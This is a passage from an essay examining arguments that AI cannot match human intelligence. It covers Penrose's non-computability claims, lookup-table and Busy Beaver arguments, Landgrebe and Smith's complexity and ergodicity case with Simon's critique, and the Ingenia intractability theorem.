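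Orch-OR is not yet specific enough for such a test. Penrose has not identified a non-computable function that the collapse of tubulin states computes, and his own argument from Gödel's theorem makes it hard to choose one. Suppose microtubules could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. Copeland and colleagues point out that the argument applies equally to a machine with that ability, because it has a halting problem of its own that it cannot solve. If the argument shows that mathematicians are not Turing machines, it also shows that they are not these stronger machines, or any stronger ones that physics might provide. Penrose noticed the difficulty in 1994 and suggested that the brain's power might lie between that of a Turing machine and that of a machine that solves the halting problem. Logicians have proved that such intermediate levels exist, but the argument applies to them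 too.

Copeland and colleagues still regard a non-computable brain as a serious hypothesis, though they find no empirical evidence for it. They recommend separating it from the argument about Gödel so that physicists and biologists can investigate it like any other hypothesis. Before better measurements of microtubules could supply evidence, someone would have to write down a law of collapse that fits known physics and prove that no program can calculate its outcomes.

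## What a non-computable component would put out of reach

Suppose Penrose is right that some part of the brain works in a way that no program can calculate. Everything a person does in a lifetime would still be finite, and some program can reproduce any finite behaviour. So a non-computable part of the brain would not by itself mean that people can do things that digital computers never will.

### The finite-behaviour argument

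In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose wrote that questioning a robot for long enough ought to reveal its lack of consciousness. The philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, replied that a computer could in principle store an answer to every possible series of questions. His argument, extended from conversation to a whole life, has these steps.

1. People live for a limited time and can respond only so many times in a second.
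2. At any moment, a person's senses can tell apart only finitely many inputs, and the person can make only finitely many distinguishable movements.
3. There are therefore only finitely many histories of input that a person could live through.
4. A table could list each of these histories with a response that the person might give.
5. The table is finite, so some program can store it and look up the responses.

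Maudlin treats everything typed so far as one long question, so the answers stored in the table can refer back to earlier ones. He assumes only something mild, such as that Penrose could not understand a sentence that took 100,000 years to pronounce. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, observes that the table could also include a person's voice, gestures and facial expressions. An immortal person would need an infinite table, but Aaronson considers this irrelevant because people decide that strangers have minds after a few minutes of conversation.

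Nobody could build such a table. In *Consciousness Is Finite (But I Don't Mind)*, Aaronson gives an upper limit for the number of possible human lives:

(A × B)^(K × T)

A is the number of possible inputs at each moment, B the number of possible outputs, K the number of moments in a second, and T the length of a life in seconds. Neurons fire at most about once per millisecond, so K is about 1,000, and a life of 80 years has about 2.5 trillion moments. Even if there were only two possible inputs and two possible outputs at each moment, the formula would give a number with about 1.5 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

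A table for short typed messages would also be far too big. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, as much as one coin toss. By that estimate, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible messages of 1,000 characters. Even the plausible messages of 270 characters would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

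### Unlimited ability or no short program

Penrose anticipated a version of this objection, in which a computer stores all the theorems that humanity will prove until well into the future. His answer, which Maudlin quotes, was that a computer might produce the right output by chance, but the odds against it are "absurdly enormous". Maudlin replies that chance is irrelevant, because a computer with the right answers stored cannot get them wrong. Penrose also objected that such a table gives no reason to believe any statement in it. This is a fair complaint, but Aaronson points out that in making it, Penrose gives up the claim that no computer could behave as a person does.

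One way to rescue the claim is to apply it to an idealised person with unlimited time and memory. This kind of idealisation works for a ten-digit pocket calculator, because everyone understands how it would add longer numbers if it had room for more digits. Maudlin argues that nobody has a similar understanding of what Penrose would do with a bigger brain. It isn't clear where the extra neurons should go, and simulating the bigger brain would require a different program. A non-computable component might obey a law that covers inputs of every size, which would make the idealised ability well defined. Even then, the component would make no difference to any test a living person could finish.

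The claim could instead be that no program short enough to build and fast enough to use can match a person. Aaronson suggests that Penrose may have something like this in mind. This claim is about a program's length and speed, not computability. A short program can often replace a huge table. A table for multiplying any two 20-digit numbers has about 10⁴⁰ rows, but the method children learn at school fits on a page. A program could imitate Winston Churchill by storing every possible quip and reply, but the interesting question is whether a much shorter program could do it. Aaronson adds that nobody knows how to prove this is impossible, even if people could agree on what counts as simulating Churchill.

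A non-computable component would still remove one reason to expect a manageable program that matches a person. If the brain's work is computable, a simulation of its 86 billion neurons would be such a program, enormous but vastly smaller than the table. If the brain's work is not computable, a manageable program might still exist, because a program can reach the same results by a different method.

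### What the component might do

A non-computable process could take place in neurons without improving anyone's thinking. Maudlin imagines a mathematician whose brain checks all infinitely many whole numbers to see whether each is the sum of four squares. No Turing machine can complete that check, but one can give the right answer, "yes", which Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770. A program could therefore match what she achieves even though it could not simulate what happens in her brain. If real brains have a non-computable component like this one, it sets no limit on what AI can achieve.

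The component might instead supply random choices. These are useful in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who follows a pattern will lose to an opponent who notices it. But randomness doesn't let a computer compute any functions it couldn't compute without it, and many processors already contain a physical source of random numbers.

Randomness is also a poor explanation of mathematical insight. Maudlin notes that the collapse of quantum states in *Shadows of the Mind* happens at random times. If mathematicians' conclusions depended on when these collapses occurred in their brains, mathematicians would disagree with one another. Since they mostly agree, the exact timing probably doesn't matter, and a computable law of collapse would explain those conclusions equally well.

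Only an oracle, a component that gives correct answers to a non-computable problem, would give people an ability that no program could fully match. Aaronson stresses that Penrose needs something this strong, and that a quantum computer would be much too weak. He once asked Penrose whether the brain might also solve problems that even a machine with an oracle for the halting problem could not. Penrose said he would conjecture that too.

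If the brain contained an oracle, every program would fail on some of the questions that an idealised person could answer. A program with a large enough lookup table could still answer all the questions up to any fixed length. In practice, the limit would appear as a set of problems that people solved quickly and reliably while every program we could practically run was slow or wrong. That set might be narrow. An oracle that helped mathematicians would not stop computers from recognising faces or translating novels, unless those abilities depended on it too.

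### What an oracle would look like

The Busy Beaver problem gives some idea of how a person with an oracle would behave. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of a non-computable function. It concerns Turing machines that have n states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape filled with 0s. Some of these machines halt and others run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

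A program that could calculate S(n) for every n could solve the halting problem for these machines. It would run each n-state machine for S(n) steps, and any machine still running after that would never stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every machine, so no program can calculate S(n) for every n. Someone with an oracle for the halting problem could sort the machines into those that stop and those that don't as fast as they could read each machine's rules.

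People have found the Busy Beaver values very slowly. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value, which is 47,176,870. An online group, most of whose contributors had no academic post, finished the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

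1. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. Leaving out duplicates, and differences in rules that a machine never uses, reduced the number to 181,385,789.
2. The group wrote programs called deciders, each of which can settle whether machines of certain kinds halt. Many of the deciders look for a set of situations that a machine can never leave and in which it never halts.
3. Thirteen machines defeated all the deciders, and each needed its own proof. One of them begins to repeat itself only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.
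4. Two members of the group wrote twelve of these thirteen proofs in the language of Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. A contributor known as mxdys reused them in a Coq version of the whole argument, which completed the proof.

The six-state value is unknown. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, 608 machines were still unsolved on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. One of them, Antihydra, halts only if, at some point in a certain sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. The sequence starts at 8, and each number n is followed by 3n/2 if n is even or (3n − 1)/2 if n is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on.

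Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often as Antihydra runs, and by one estimate the chance that it ever halts is less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. But nobody has been able to prove that it never halts. For another six-state machine, researchers estimate a 3/5 chance that it runs forever and a 2/5 chance that it halts. Someone with an oracle would know whether each machine halts.

People working on the busy beaver problem behave as if they have no halting oracle. They use partial methods, rely heavily on computers and get stuck on machines that resemble famous unsolved problems. Programs also do a growing share of the work, and bbchallenge notes that AI has assisted with many of the last thousand or so six-state machines.

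The brain might still have an oracle for some other problem, or one that people cannot consult at will. For example, a neuron combines thousands of signals within milliseconds, but a person cannot add a thousand numbers at a glance. The people who invented the deciders and the thirteen separate proofs might also have used non-computable insight to find them. However, a program that worked through all possible Coq proofs in order would eventually reach the same result, so such insight would only have saved time.

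An oracle's advantage on machines of any fixed size is also one of speed. Now that the five-state Busy Beaver value is known, a laptop can determine whether any five-state machine halts, as an oracle would, by running it for 47,176,870 steps. The six-state value would work the same way, but it is larger than a tower of ten million 10s, each raised to the power of the one above. Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* describes the jump from five states to six as one from the millions to beyond observable reality.

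With more states, the value may be impossible to prove. One 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts only if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no proof from its axioms can establish the value of S(748). If a person could reliably supply such values, that would be strong evidence for an oracle, but others would have no general way to check the values.

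### Capacity and experience

Many people who say that computers will never have minds are talking about experience, such as what it is like to taste chocolate or feel pain. But a computer might have a capacity without any experience. Aaronson points out that, conversely, non-computability does not explain experience. If being a Turing machine doesn't feel like anything, it isn't clear why adding an oracle would change that.

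Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern input-output behaviour, the algorithm that produces it, or the physical substrate that runs the algorithm. They also grade the objections by strength. The weakest objections challenge the claim that computation alone determines consciousness but leave open whether digital systems can be conscious. Stronger ones imply that digital consciousness is unlikely in practice, and the strongest that it is impossible. The table gives five of their examples, and its last column adds what each would mean for performance.

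| Level | What consciousness is said to require | Digital consciousness would be | Limit on performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | Insight beyond any formal system (Lucas and Penrose) | Impossible | Yes |
| Input-output behaviour | An impractical amount of computation | Unlikely | Yes, in practice |
| Algorithm | Analogue processing | Impossible | Only if digital approximations are not good enough |
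| Physical substrate | The right physical cause and effect (integrated information theory) | Impossible | No |
| Physical substrate | The complex organisation of living things (Seth) | Unlikely | Not by itself |

Only three of the fourteen objections concern input-output behaviour. If integrated information theory is true, an entirely unconscious system could behave just as a conscious one does. The theory measures consciousness by how the parts of a system physically affect one another, and it gives a score of zero to any network without feedback. Campero and colleagues point out that such networks can implement any input-output function.

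John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument of this type. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions written in Chinese. He follows an English rulebook for manipulating the symbols and sends out answers that a native speaker would find good. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese, so a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. Campero and colleagues leave the argument unclassified because its target could be either old-fashioned programs made of explicit rules or all computation. On either reading, it cannot belong at the level of input-output behaviour, since Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's. He thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, so the argument fits best at the level of the physical substrate.

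The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. On his view, a brain's basic task is to keep a body alive, which involves every level of its biology, so mind and brain can't be separated the way software and hardware can. He also accepts that AI systems are arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways, and expects them to get smarter. His view could therefore be right without limiting what AI systems can do.

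One reply is that some capacities may depend on experience, in which case a system without it would perform worse. There is some evidence for this in people with damage to the main visual area of the brain. Some of them can point quite accurately at objects they say they cannot see, but they rarely use this information unless someone asks them to guess. However, the damage removes a great deal of visual processing along with the experience, so it isn't clear which loss impairs their behaviour.

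*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, 2026) proposes the opposite hypothesis, that if a system can learn a function from behaviour, the function needs no component that is invisible in behaviour. This is an assumption for researchers to test, and Zhao names experience, self-awareness and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) as possible exceptions. But much of metacognition does show in behaviour. Someone who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets about 80 right has judged their own reliability well, and a program can be tested the same way.

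To turn this reply into a limit on AI, its defenders would have to show both that a particular task requires experience in any system that performs it, not just in people, and that computers cannot have experience. The finite-behaviour argument makes the first hard to establish, because a table of stored responses, if one could be built, could perform any task of limited length without experience.

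### Machines that use the same physics

In Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, Penrose said that people who knew how to harness the relevant physics could in principle build a genuinely intelligent device, perhaps not even a biological one. But he said "it certainly is not going to be via computing". His limit therefore applies to digital computers, not to every artificial system. Campero and colleagues similarly say that if consciousness requires analogue processing, that would not rule it out in neuromorphic chips, which work more like nervous tissue.

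Such a device could be mostly an ordinary computer. Its program would send certain questions to a component that used the non-computable process, then continue with the answers. Nobody can design that component yet, because nobody has found the process or written down its law. But if neurons already use the process, engineers might be able to build the component from living neurons without understanding how it works. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that about 800,000 living neurons, grown on a chip that could stimulate them and record their activity, had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. If living neurons do something that no program can calculate, a larger hybrid of neurons and chip might do it too.

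## The objection that minds are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith believe that no machine will ever match human intelligence. They call themselves strict materialists, and their argument, unlike Penrose's, requires no new physics. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they argue that nobody can obtain the mathematical model such a machine would have to run.

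### The argument from missing models

Landgrebe and Smith restated their argument in October 2026. It has these steps.

1. A computer executes algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Mathematics can model a complex system only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. The human organism in its natural and social surroundings is a complex system, and intelligence depends on the working of the whole.
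4. Nobody can therefore obtain a model good enough to reproduce human intelligence.
5. Without such a model, no amount of computation will reproduce it.

Complex systems, in the sense meant here, include the weather, stock markets and organisms. Their parts, the roles of those parts and even the range of possible states change, and energy flows in from outside. A laptop is complicated, with billions of parts, but engineers can predict what it will do, so Landgrebe and Smith call it a "logic system" instead.

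The evidence offered for step 3 is that even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, impairs thinking. This shows that human thinking depends on many processes at once, but not that every intelligent system needs the same ones. Similarly, a petrol car stops when its fuel pump fails, but an electric car runs without one.

Campero and colleagues list Landgrebe and Smith among those who think chaos makes consciousness non-computable. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about intelligence is different, as the 2026 paper makes explicit. They claim that nobody can find out a complex system's equations, parameters and starting state, not that its dynamics are "uncomputable once known". They also doubt the physical Church-Turing thesis, but their argument does not need it to be false.

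Simulating a brain from the laws of quantum mechanics would require the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and a description of the brain's surroundings. Storing even one eight-byte number per particle would take about 400,000 times as much space as synapse-level images of a whole brain.

Nobody is likely to copy a brain particle by particle, but the argument from the brain only requires a program to match the brain to the accuracy that matters. Meteorologists, for example, simulate storms without tracking air molecules. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show that every coarser model of the brain would fail, including one that a network learns from data. Their main argument for this is that people and their surroundings are not ergodic.

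### Ergodicity and learning from the past

In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. One person who throws a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who each throw it once.

Landgrebe and Smith take a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier across players is

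(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who keeps going gets each multiplier about half the time, and her wealth changes in a typical round by a factor of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%.

Two rounds show how both can be true. If four players start with £100 each and each gets a different one of the four equally likely sequences of results, they finish with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected average is about £13,150, because a few enormous winners hold nearly all the wealth. The typical player has 52 pence left, and only about one in seven is ahead.

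A learning program's error on past examples is used to estimate its error on future ones. The estimate is reliable only if future examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future cases will always differ from the training data. If they are right, good performance in training does not guarantee good performance later.

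They are right that there is no guarantee when the distribution changes. But a process can be non-ergodic without changing its rules. The gamble has the same rule in every round, and a program that compared each player's wealth before and after a round would soon learn it. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, but it shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent learning.

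A program can also adapt to a non-ergodic process, in which the long-run average of a single run can differ from the average over many runs. For example, someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and tosses that coin forever. The share of heads in any single run approaches 90% or 10%, but the average over many runs is 50%. A program trained on many such runs can still predict a new one well, because the first few tosses usually show which coin was picked. If the first three tosses are heads, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is the 90% coin.

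Machine learning would fail in a world that changed so completely that the past was no guide to the future, but so would people, because brains also learn from the past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they regard this ability as intelligence. Yet evolution and years of experience have prepared an adult who handles a new situation well. A driver in an unfamiliar city, for example, can draw on her experience of other streets. Experiments are needed to find out how far artificial networks can generalise beyond their training, because the mathematics of ergodicity does not settle the question.

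### How people cope with a complex world

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, finds two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. Both use the pair's notion of an adequate model, one whose predictions are accurate enough for its purpose. He calls the first the coping argument.

1. Some complex systems have no adequate model that a computer can run.
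2. People cope with such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope with these systems only by running adequate models of them.
4. Brains are therefore not computers.

Simon uses "brains are computers" to mean that computations in the brain explain human-level intelligence. He accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument, but doubts that adequate models are as rare as Landgrebe and Smith suppose. The motion of three or more bodies under gravity has no general exact formula and can be chaotic. Yet NASA flew a spacecraft at 14,000 miles an hour into an asteroid 160 metres wide and 7 million miles away, and changed the asteroid's course.

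Simon also rejects a short proof in the book, which holds that because a program runs on a logic system, it can only model a logic system. His counterexample is the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules produce patterns so intricate that usually the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. Landgrebe and Smith replied that such programs only imitate some of the output of complex systems. That may be true, but having a cognitive capacity means producing the right output, so imitating that output is enough.

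His main objection is that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models, premise 2 is false, because people often do worse than that. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so travellers pack both sun lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. If "cope" means getting by as people actually do, premise 3 is false, because people rely heavily on rules of thumb, and a computer can follow those too.

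Landgrebe and Smith agreed that this argument is flawed but denied having made it. They still maintain that engineers will never get a machine to do some things people can do, such as look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply. These are harder than packing an umbrella, and no simple rule of thumb covers them. But a comedian can silence a heckler without an adequate model of the audience, so the lack of such a model cannot be what prevents a machine from doing the same.

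Simon adds that complexity and chaos don't make something intelligent, since hurricanes have both and are not intelligent. He argues that a brain must harness its complexity somehow, and he finds it hard to think of a better explanation than that its parts work together as computing units. This argument rests on the best explanation available, so it would lose its force if someone described a non-computational mechanism that could harness that complexity.

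### Copying one brain and building another mind

Simon's second reconstruction, the emulation argument, concerns the brain itself.

1. Some complex systems have no adequate model that a computer can run.
2. The brain is one of these systems.
3. Without an adequate model of the brain, nobody can emulate it on a computer.
4. If nobody can emulate the brain on a computer, the brain is not a computer.
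5. The brain is therefore not a computer.

He accepts premise 2 for the sake of argument too, although some evidence suggests that a healthy brain works near the edge of chaos rather than in chaos. He objects that "emulate" can mean either copying a particular brain or making a new system of the same general type. If it means copying a particular brain, premise 3 is plausible, because we may never be able to predict everything a particular person will decide, but premise 4 is false, because a program could have human-level intelligence without being a copy of anyone. If it means making another system with human-level intelligence, premise 3 has no support, because nobody has shown that this requires a precise model of an existing brain.

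Nobody can predict every answer an artificial network will give without knowing its exact weights, so the argument would also imply that the network isn't computable, even though it is certainly a computer program.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer model of the mind to a weather forecast, which reproduces only part of the real weather. The comparison supports Simon's case better than theirs, because a weather model can produce realistic hurricanes even though it can't predict which houses a real one will hit next month. Similarly, a forecast of the chaotic doubling process soon diverges from the true series, but in the long run both spend half their time above 0.5.

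A defender of Landgrebe and Smith could answer that doubling has such stable long-run averages because it is an ergodic process, and that a brain is not ergodic. But billions of people with different genes, languages and histories have all learned to talk and plan. These capacities recur in nearly all brains, even if each brain is unrepeatable in other ways, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that mathematics is good at capturing what recurs.

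Simon compares artificial intelligence to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that placed beats on a coarse grid and could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing. Musicians still made music with it. The comparison shows only that failing to imitate people exactly is not the same as lacking intelligence. Simon does not claim that it proves a program can be intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith might instead make the weaker claim that only a system with the features of a complex system can be intelligent. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, answers that digital systems may have all seven features listed in their book.

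| Feature | Meaning | Simon's digital counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Parts, boundaries and interactions change | Training changes a network's weights |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part do different jobs | Layers with different functions |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | Arguably present inside simulated worlds such as the Game of Life |
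| Non-ergodicity | Averages over possible states do not predict the system's path | Training can get stuck at one imperfect solution |
| Drivenness | Outside energy keeps the system from settling down | Arguably present inside simulated worlds |
| Context-dependence | The boundary with the surroundings keeps shifting | Attention lets a model take account of context |
| Chaos | Small differences grow | Training can pass along the border between different solutions |

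Some of these matches are loose. Using context in a text, for example, is not the same as having a shifting boundary. The more basic problem for the weaker claim is that Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that intelligence requires all seven features. The fact that a brain cell involves several physical forces doesn't show that planning a journey requires them.

### What "impossible" means

In his review of the book, Rapaport distinguishes the claim that no mathematics known today can model complex systems from the stronger claim that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim. They cite the unsolvability of the halting problem as an example of the impossibility they mean, but they offer no comparable proof, and much of their evidence concerns "existing" mathematics. They add that suitable new mathematics would have to be a greater advance than calculus,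 and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

Landgrebe and Smith also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion without a proof like Turing's, because it would violate well-tested laws about energy. But no law of thermodynamics limits how well a program can reason. The 2026 paper still claims that no machine will ever have general intelligence, even though it describes the obstacle as the "in-practice unobtainability" of models. Practical obstacles can be permanent, but the failure of current methods is weak evidence that this one is.

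Rapaport also complains that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection in their book. When they discuss self-driving cars, for instance, they ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. He would ask whether such cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith answered that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said that nobody understands how a foraging parrot solves a new problem at its first attempt, so nobody knows how to emulate the parrot at any level of exactness.

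This answer assumes that engineers must understand an ability before they can build something that has it, which is not true of trained networks. Engineers trained language models without first writing equations for English. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that language models are computable partial models that produce mostly correct syntax.

They extend their objection to these "huge implicit models", which they think will never capture a complex system as a whole. But the missing equations are no longer the obstacle, so the objection depends mostly on the argument about ergodicity and training data. They also argue that there are far too many possible conversations for any training set to cover. Rapaport points out that people converse anyway, and no child has heard more than a tiny fraction of the sentences she will later understand. He likens the book's case to arguing that nobody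 can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

### Uses that nobody could list in advance

Another argument for a limit comes from biology. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) starts from affordances, the possibilities for action that a thing offers a particular agent. A person can use a screwdriver to turn screws, but also to open a tin of paint, wedge a window or scratch a message on a wall.

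1. Nobody can list in advance all the uses of an object.
2. No algorithm can therefore deal with these uses.
3. Organisms discover and exploit new uses.
4. Organisms can therefore do something that algorithms cannot, and the present algorithmic approach to AI will not produce general intelligence.

The first step is plausible, since the uses of a screwdriver depend on who holds it, what they want and what else is nearby. But the second step doesn't follow from the first. No finite list contains every whole number, yet a short program can generate them one after another. For the second step to follow, Roli and colleagues also have to claim that no rule could generate the uses.

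Even that would not be enough, because an agent never needs the complete list. Someone locked out of a house needs only one way in. Suppose a robot arm can carry out any of 100 commands every tenth of a second. In one minute it has 100⁶⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰⁰, possible sequences of commands. These include everything it could do with a screwdriver in that minute, even uses nobody has thought of. The search is computable, but trying every sequence would take far too long, so the robot has to learn which ones are worth trying.

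Roboticists already treat affordances as something to learn. According to *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), an agent must learn them for itself, because the same surroundings offer different possibilities to agents with different bodies. A robot can push an object, observe what happens and improve its predictions. If it discovers that a screwdriver will hold a door open, it has learned this from the objects themselves, without a programmer having to list that use. The argument is therefore much stronger against a program with a fixed list of actions than against one that learns.

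The biologist Johannes Jaeger has since shifted the emphasis from finding uses to deciding what matters. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that an organism lives in a world without ready-made problems and first has to work out what is relevant to it. They think an algorithm can deal only with problems that its rules already define, explicitly or implicitly. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Jaeger argues that this difference arises because living things build and maintain themselves and set their own goals. The editorial *Varieties of agency* summarises the conclusion as being that algorithmic systems have no genuine cognition, because they have no problem of relevance to solve.

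The difference is real, since a hungry animal that ignores food will die, whereas an AI system usually gets its objective from people and loses nothing by failing. But where a goal comes from is a separate question from what a system can do to pursue it. Researchers can test how well a system picks out what is relevant to a given goal, and a chess program that examines only the promising moves has a little of this ability. The word "implicitly" also weakens the claim. A learning program's rules implicitly cover everything it could learn from its surroundings, much as an animal's genes and physiology limit what it can come to care about.

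A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper "How Organisms Come to Know the World"* disputes a related claim, that AI systems lack an internal history from which their actions arise. The commenter replies that a language model's weights record its training and its context window records the recent past. This answers the point about history but not the one about self-maintenance. To show that a lack of self-maintenance limits AI performance, Jaeger would need to identify a task that no system can do without it.

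### Treating the brain as a computer

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, spent her early career trying to build computational models of cells in the visual system. Her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) examines how neuroscientists simplify the brain in order to study it. *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026), an interview with her, covers three of their strategies: drawing analogies, describing things mathematically and explaining a whole through its parts. The analogy between the brain and a computer has been very productive, but a model can be useful without resembling the brain in every respect, so the usefulness of computational models does not show that the brain is a computer.

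Simple equations describe many cells in the visual cortex well when an animal looks at bars and gratings, which experimenters often use. In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that scientists understood no more than about a fifth of what the primary visual cortex does under natural conditions. Later neural networks, trained on recordings of brain activity in mice watching films, have done much better. Still, when researchers choose conditions in which the brain behaves simply, a model's success is weak evidence about the conditions they left out. This weakens the case from successful models that everything the brain does is computable.

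Her criticism is strongest against Sutskever's version of the argument from the brain, which holds that the brain is itself a computer. The argument requires only that a program can match what the brain achieves, whether or not the brain is a computer.

Jaeger goes further in Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*. He accuses believers in uploading of mistaking a model for the thing it models, and he calls the computational theory of mind a metaphysical belief that no experiment could test. He may be right about the claim that a program would have experiences, but anyone can test claims about its capacities by giving it a task and seeing whether it succeeds.

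Chirimuuta and Cooperrider also discuss whether consciousness is more like chess or football. People can play chess with wooden pieces, on a screen or by post, because only the positions and moves matter. Football needs a real ball and bodies that can kick it. Capacities differ in the same way. Proving a theorem is like chess, because a proof that a program finds is still a proof. Rapaport argues that simulating an activity made of information can amount to doing it. A program that simulates a football match moves no ball, and would have to control a robot to play.

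## Capacities that are computable but too costly to compute or learn

Premise 4 of the argument from the brain is that people can find the right network with attainable amounts of data, time and energy. This could be false even if the brain's work is entirely computable, because a program that can do everything a person can might exist but take too many resources to find.

Some computable tasks have no fast algorithm. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play perfect chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. But people don't play perfect chess, and their brains do what they can do in seconds or hours, using cells that fire at most about a thousand times a second. If ordinary computable processes in those cells are enough to produce human abilities, a program could go through the same steps with a manageable amount of computation. Running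 the right program is therefore probably feasible, but it is less certain that anyone can find it.

One obstacle is a shortage of data. Suppose the right answer depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, which can combine in more than a billion ways. If the answers follow no pattern, seeing the answers for a million combinations doesn't help a learner predict the rest. Another obstacle is the time needed to search for a solution. A short program can decode an encrypted message quickly if it has the key. Trying every possible 128-bit key would take a computer about ten trillion years, even at a billion billion keys a second.

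### The Ingenia Theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that training a human-like AI is intractable. They accept premise 2, since they assume cognition is a form of computation. Their other assumptions favour their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free examples of human behaviour and may use any training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

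They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that people might show in situation s. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, whose output A(s) satisfies

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

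for situations drawn at random. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε may even shrink as situations get longer, provided that it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. The training method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition.

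The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example is a string of n binary digits labeled 0 or 1. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold. Either some fast program within a size limit predicts every label correctly, or no program within the limit does more than negligibly better than chance. The problem is to determine which.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though it sounds easy. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows.

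1. Suppose that some fast training method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and let the method learn from the examples.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat the training and testing many times, and keep the program with the best score.
4. If some program predicts every label, at least one of the training runs will almost certainly have produced a program that beats chance by a measurable margin. If no program can beat chance, none of them will have.
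5. The best score therefore reveals which case holds. This would be a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, so if there is no such solution, there is no such training method.

For strings of n = 10,000 digits and a margin of 1/n, the best program would score at least 50.01% in the first case. In the second, for one choice of a constant in the definition, no program could score more than about 10⁻²⁸ of a percentage point above 50%. Telling these scores apart takes a great many test examples, but the number grows only with the square of n.

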